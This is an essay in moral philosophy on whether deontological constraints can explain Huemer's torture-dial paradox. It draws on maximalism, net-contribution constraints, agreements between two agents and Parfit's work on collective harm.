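Sam can defuse a bomb only by cutting a red wire and a blue wire at the same moment, and cutting either one alone would set it off. It would be wrong to cut only the blue wire, but given that he is cutting the red one, he ought to cut the blue one too. Because the first premise includes the words "given that", it doesn't imply that he acts wrongly.

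The second premise seems true because Mary increases Alan's pain only to spare Bill a greater amount of pain, and people who accept constraints don't usually allow that. Huemer even supposes that Bill gets relief only because the extra current passes through someone in Alan's machine, which means Mary uses Alan as a means. The third premise applies the same reasoning to Bill, who doesn't deserve any torture, however much relief he has just had.

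The fifth premise is hard to deny. If a single dial lowered each prisoner's pain by one level, Mary should surely turn it. Huemer thinks that whether behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one act or two. He compares this with Galileo's objection to Aristotle, who held that heavier things fall faster. On that view, a musket ball and a cannon ball tied together should fall faster than the cannon ball alone if we count them as one object, and slower if we count them as two.

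### Judging whole courses of action first

A deontologist can try to avoid the problem by changing what the constraint applies to. Portmore (2015) discusses maximalism in *Maximalism and Rational Control*. On this view, we apply the moral test directly only to maximal options, which are complete courses of action that no more specific option includes. A smaller act is permissible only because it is part of a permissible larger one. For example, if I may bake, this is because I may bake some particular thing and then do some particular thing with it.

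Campbell Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017) explains the problem this solves. Plausibly, if an act is permissible, so is anything one must do in doing it. But a whole act may have the feature that makes acts permissible while its parts lack it. In the dials case, for example, turning both dials harms nobody, but turning the first harms Alan.

According to maximalism, turning only the first dial is wrong, but turning the first dial is permissible because Mary can do it as part of turning both. The second premise is therefore false unless it refers to turning the first dial and leaving the second alone. Sam's case supports this reading, because the wrong act there would be cutting only one wire.

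But Portmore deliberately leaves open what makes a complete course of action permissible under maximalism. If a course is wrong whenever any part of it harms someone, Mary still may not turn both dials. If it is permissible whenever everyone ends up better off, Mary may save someone's life and later beat him up, an implication Huemer points out in a note. Deigan's constraint on net contributions avoids both results. If Mary turns both dials, her net contribution to Alan's pain is 1 − 2 = −1, and the same is true for Bill's, so the constraint permits it. It still forbids the beating, which is a separate harm from the death she prevented.

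Timing causes another difficulty for maximalism, because Portmore holds that an agent's options include only what she now controls. Once Mary has turned the first dial, her only options are to leave Alan at 4 and Bill at 1, or to turn the second dial and hurt Bill to help Alan. So maximalism seems to let her start turning both dials and then forbid her to finish, unless it also takes account of what she has already done. She could avoid the problem by turning both dials at the same time.

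### Does it matter who turned the first dial?

Huemer considers a suggestion similar to maximalism, though he doesn't discuss maximalism by name. On this suggestion, an act is exempt from the constraint if it belongs to a set of acts that benefits everyone concerned. He thinks deontologists have no reason to accept this except to escape his argument, and he gives several cases against it.

In Torture Reduction 1, another guard has already injured Alan, so Alan's pain is at level 4 and Bill's is at level 1 when Mary arrives. She has one dial, which would bring both to 2. A deontologist will presumably say that she may not hurt Bill to help Alan. In Torture Reduction 2, Mary has lost her memory and doesn't know whether she or another guard caused the injury. Torture Reduction 3 is the same, except that someone caused Alan's extra pain by turning a dial that also relieved Bill. Huemer finds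 it very implausible that Mary must find out who did it before she may act, because the prisoners have the same rights either way.

He grants that if she hurt Alan, she may owe him something. But she can't meet that obligation at Bill's expense. In an example he takes from Judith Thomson, a surgeon has poisoned five patients and now regrets it. The surgeon is still not permitted to kill a healthy patient for the organs that would save them, even though he will have murdered five people if he doesn't.

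These cases are less damaging to Deigan's constraint. If Mary turned the first dial, turning the second leaves her with a net contribution of −1 to each prisoner's pain. If another guard turned the first, turning the second makes her contribution to Bill's pain +1. An agent's past can matter, since A has to remove the weight she added to the scale while D may walk past. But it does seem strange that Bill should have less protection against Mary because she helped him earlier. Huemer rightly says that benefiting Bill wouldn't entitle her to punch him in the nose, but turning the second dial is more like tying two balloons to the scale and then taking one back.

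In Delayed Torture Transfer, Mary turns only the first dial and leaves her job. Ten years later, she finds the same two men in the same situation at another prison, and turns only the second. Huemer thinks that deontologists will condemn both acts, and that shortening the delay to one second shouldn't change this. But with a ten-year delay, there are two episodes of torture. Mary made the first worse for Alan and the second worse for Bill, and she never made up for either. With a one-second delay, Alan spends a second at level 4 and the rest of the same episode at level 2. On Deigan's view, the verdict depends on whether both dials affect the same harm, which will sometimes be unclear.

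Huemer also rejects some simpler replies. One is that Mary hasn't harmed Bill, because his pain falls overall. But if Jane turns up the current on a machine that is breaking down, and her victim's pain also falls overall, she has plainly harmed him. Jane didn't cause the breakdown, however, whereas Mary did turn the first dial. Another reply is that the second turn compensates Alan for the first. Huemer answers that if I have stolen $100 from one person, I may not steal $50 from another to compensate the first.

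The last reply is that each prisoner would consent to his own increase on condition that Mary turns the other dial too. But each might consent only to the dial that helps him, and this needn't be irrational. If a mugger is going to punch or shoot me, I prefer the punch, but I don't consent to it. If the prisoners refuse consent in this way, Mary would have to leave both dials alone, although each prisoner would rather she turned both than neither.

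Huemer concludes that consequentialism is the only natural solution, since it permits Mary to turn either dial or both. That conclusion seems too strong for a case with one agent, because someone who accepts a constraint on net contributions can permit both turns together while forbidding either alone.

### One dial each

Now suppose that Mary can reach only the first dial, and another guard, Leo, can reach only the second.

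| | Leo leaves his dial alone | Leo turns his dial |
|---|---|---|
| Mary leaves her dial alone | Alan 3, Bill 3 | Alan 1, Bill 4 |
| Mary turns her dial | Alan 4, Bill 1 | Alan 2, Bill 2 |

Mary makes Alan's pain one level worse by turning her dial, whatever Leo does, and Leo makes Bill's one level worse by turning his, whatever Mary does. Maximalism no longer helps, because Leo's turn isn't one of Mary's options. Her complete course of action can't include his turn, so it can't make hers permissible that way. Deigan's constraint forbids both turns too, since Mary's net contribution to Alan's pain is +1 and Leo's to Bill's is +1. The prisoners stay at level 3 if both guards obey the constraint, but are at level 2 if both break it.

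This pattern may arise without such odd machines. Tomlin (2022) argues in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* that a set of acts that affects who comes into existence can be worse for nobody, even though each act in the set is worse for someone.

Suppose first that Mary and Leo agree that each will turn a dial only if the other does. If Mary refuses, Leo does nothing and both prisoners stay at 3. If she joins in, both go down to 2. So agreeing and turning the dial, taken together, harm nobody. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes agreements of this kind, in which each person promises to do something on condition that everyone else makes the same promise. They work only if people can communicate and trust each other.

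The order of the turns still causes a problem. Once Leo has turned his dial, Alan is at 1 and Bill at 4, and Mary could leave her dial alone. Turning it would hurt Alan, and a promise to one person doesn't usually entitle anyone to hurt another. But Leo relieved Alan and added to Bill's pain only because he was relying on Mary, so Bill seems to have a claim that she do her part. This problem disappears if someone rewires the machines so that neither dial works until both guards have turned theirs. If Leo turns his, Mary then takes both prisoners from 3 to 2 by turning hers.

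Suppose that the guards have never spoken, but each correctly predicts that the other will turn a dial no matter what. Mary expects Alan to be at level 1 and Bill at level 4 if she does nothing. If she turns her dial, she hurts Alan for Bill's sake. This is very close to Torture Reduction 1. Alan can say that he would have been at level 1 if she had left him alone, which he couldn't say if Leo's help had depended on hers.

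One could instead permit each guard to turn a dial as long as the other does. Hayward (2023) points out in *Doing Our Best* that our options often depend on what other people will do, and many of them are also trying to work out what they ought to do. Mary would have to predict what Leo will do while he tries to predict what she will do. Both may turn their dials if each expects the other to, but both must hold back if each expects the other to hold back. The guards would satisfy the rule either way, and it doesn't help them reach the outcome in which the prisoners suffer less.

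Finally, Leo may agree and then fail to act. If Mary turns her dial first and there is a 0.9 chance that Leo will follow, Alan's expected pain is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, which is still less than 3. At a chance of 0.5, his expected pain is 3, and at any lower chance he would be better off if the guards had never agreed. Bill gains even if Leo doesn't act, so Alan bears all the risk.

Someone who controls both dials can face a similar problem if she can't now ensure what she will do later. Portmore discusses Professor Procrastinate, an example from Jackson and Pargetter. It would be best if the professor agreed to review a book and then wrote the review, but if he agreed, he would keep putting it off, and nobody would review the book. Portmore thinks the professor should agree if he can now make a resolution that would get the review written. If no resolution would work, writing the review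 isn't among his present options, and he should decline. Portmore says the professor has no more control over his future self than over the next United States Congress. Similarly, if Mary can't now ensure that she will turn the second dial, she should treat her later self much as she treats Leo.

### Enabling two wrongs

The blog post *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* adds a third agent to the case. Two perpetrators can each spare one victim two units of pain by inflicting one unit on the other victim, but only if you press a button. Pressing it would lower each victim's pain from level 3 to level 2. The post argues that if deontology is true, each perpetrator acts seriously wrongly. Pressing a button that only enables two serious wrongs must then be wrong too, yet it seems obvious that you may press it.

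A deontologist can reply that you lower each victim's pain by one level, so neither can complain about you. The post compares pressing the button to buying a scalpel for a surgeon who will use it to kill one patient and save five. But buying the scalpel leaves the one patient worse off, while pressing the button leaves nobody worse off. Perhaps enabling wrongs is wrong only when it leaves one of the victims worse off. A drawback of this reply is that it allows you to set in motion two acts that neither perpetrator may do.

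### Two shots and one death

In the reverse case, neither act makes a difference, but the two together kill. Parfit imagines that X and Y both shoot him, and that either shot alone would have killed him. He holds that an act harms someone only if someone is harmed more as a result than they would have been otherwise. By this test, X doesn't harm him, because Y's shot would have killed him anyway, and the same is true of Y. It would be absurd to conclude that neither of them acts wrongly.

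Parfit thinks the mistake is to look only at the effects of each act. He proposes that an act which makes nobody worse off can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that jointly harm someone. Likewise, someone may have a duty to do something that benefits no one by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together do. Petersson (2004) reports in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that the relevant set is the smallest one such that the victim would have escaped harm if nobody had done any of the acts in it. In this case, the set contains both shots.

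Petersson objects that the set of acts doesn't harm anyone by the test Parfit uses for single acts. If X and Y hadn't both fired, perhaps only one of them would have, and the victim would still be dead. To get the right answer, we have to compare the two shots with no shots at all, and the test for single acts doesn't require that comparison.

Petersson thinks each shot is wrong because of its own tendency to cause the death, which is also our reason for including it in the set. This seems a better explanation, at least for people who already believe that one can harm someone without making him worse off. On the causal account of harming, X and Y each contribute to the death, so a deontologist can condemn both without judging them as a group. But Petersson's explanation doesn't help with the dials, because Mary's turning her dial tends to cause Alan pain whether or not Leo turns his.

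### From the group to its members

If we judge each pair of acts as a whole, we get plausible verdicts. X and Y shouldn't both fire, and it is better for Mary and Leo to turn both dials than neither. But Parfit's principle deals with acts that harm nobody by themselves. To permit Mary's turn, we would have to add that an act that harms someone can be permissible because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm nobody.

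That addition permits far too much if we may choose any set of acts. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* gives the example of Jim, whose life someone saved with medicine when he was a small child. If you now kill Jim to save five people, the medicine and the killing together leave all six better off than if neither had happened. Huemer suggests that a defender could count only sets in which every act is essential to the overall benefit. But Jim wouldn't have benefited without the medicine, and the five wouldn't have benefited without the killing, so this set still qualifies.

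We could judge acts together only when they depend on each other, as Mary's and Leo's do when they have an agreement. This excludes Jim's medicine, which he would have received anyway. But when the guards' acts depend on each other, we can already permit them by asking what difference each guard makes by joining in. Judging the guards as a group changes the verdict mainly when they act independently, which is when it is hardest to explain to Alan why Leo's turn should excuse Mary's.

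What each member should do doesn't always follow from the verdict on the group either. Parfit describes a rescue in which four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred miners out of a flooding shaft. Four people are ready to do it, and a fifth could save ten lives elsewhere. If all five stand on the platform, they save the hundred, but the fifth should have gone elsewhere. If only three others are available, she should join them even if she could save fifty people on her own.

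Portmore tries to connect what a group ought to do with what its members ought to do, using a case from David Estlund. Dr. Slice can remove a patient's tumour and Dr. Patch can stitch her up afterwards. If only one of them comes to the hospital, the patient will die more painfully than if neither does. Both go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Neither could have helped by going to the hospital alone, so it is hard to say which of them did wrong. Portmore answers that each should have cared about the patient and been willing to treat her if the other was willing too. If both had been willing, each would have had a duty to come.

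This kind of requirement can't guarantee the best result for the group. As Donald Regan pointed out, a mad telepath might blow up the planet if either doctor became willing to help. Portmore therefore requires only the best result that people can achieve while responding properly to their reasons. *Cooperation, ‘Ought Morally’, and Principles of Moral Harmony* (2006) argues against adding any requirement of cooperativeness to the theory that each of us should do the best she can.

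Portmore's answer is attractive for the doctors because, if Patch is coming, it only helps the patient for Slice to come too. But Mary still hurts Alan by turning her dial, even if Leo is turning his. So it would be better to require the guards to be willing to make an agreement than to require each to turn a dial whenever the other does. If they can talk, a guard who refuses to agree is at fault for leaving both prisoners at level 3. If they can't, the constraint requires both guards to leave the dials alone, and a deontologist has to accept that the prisoners will suffer more.
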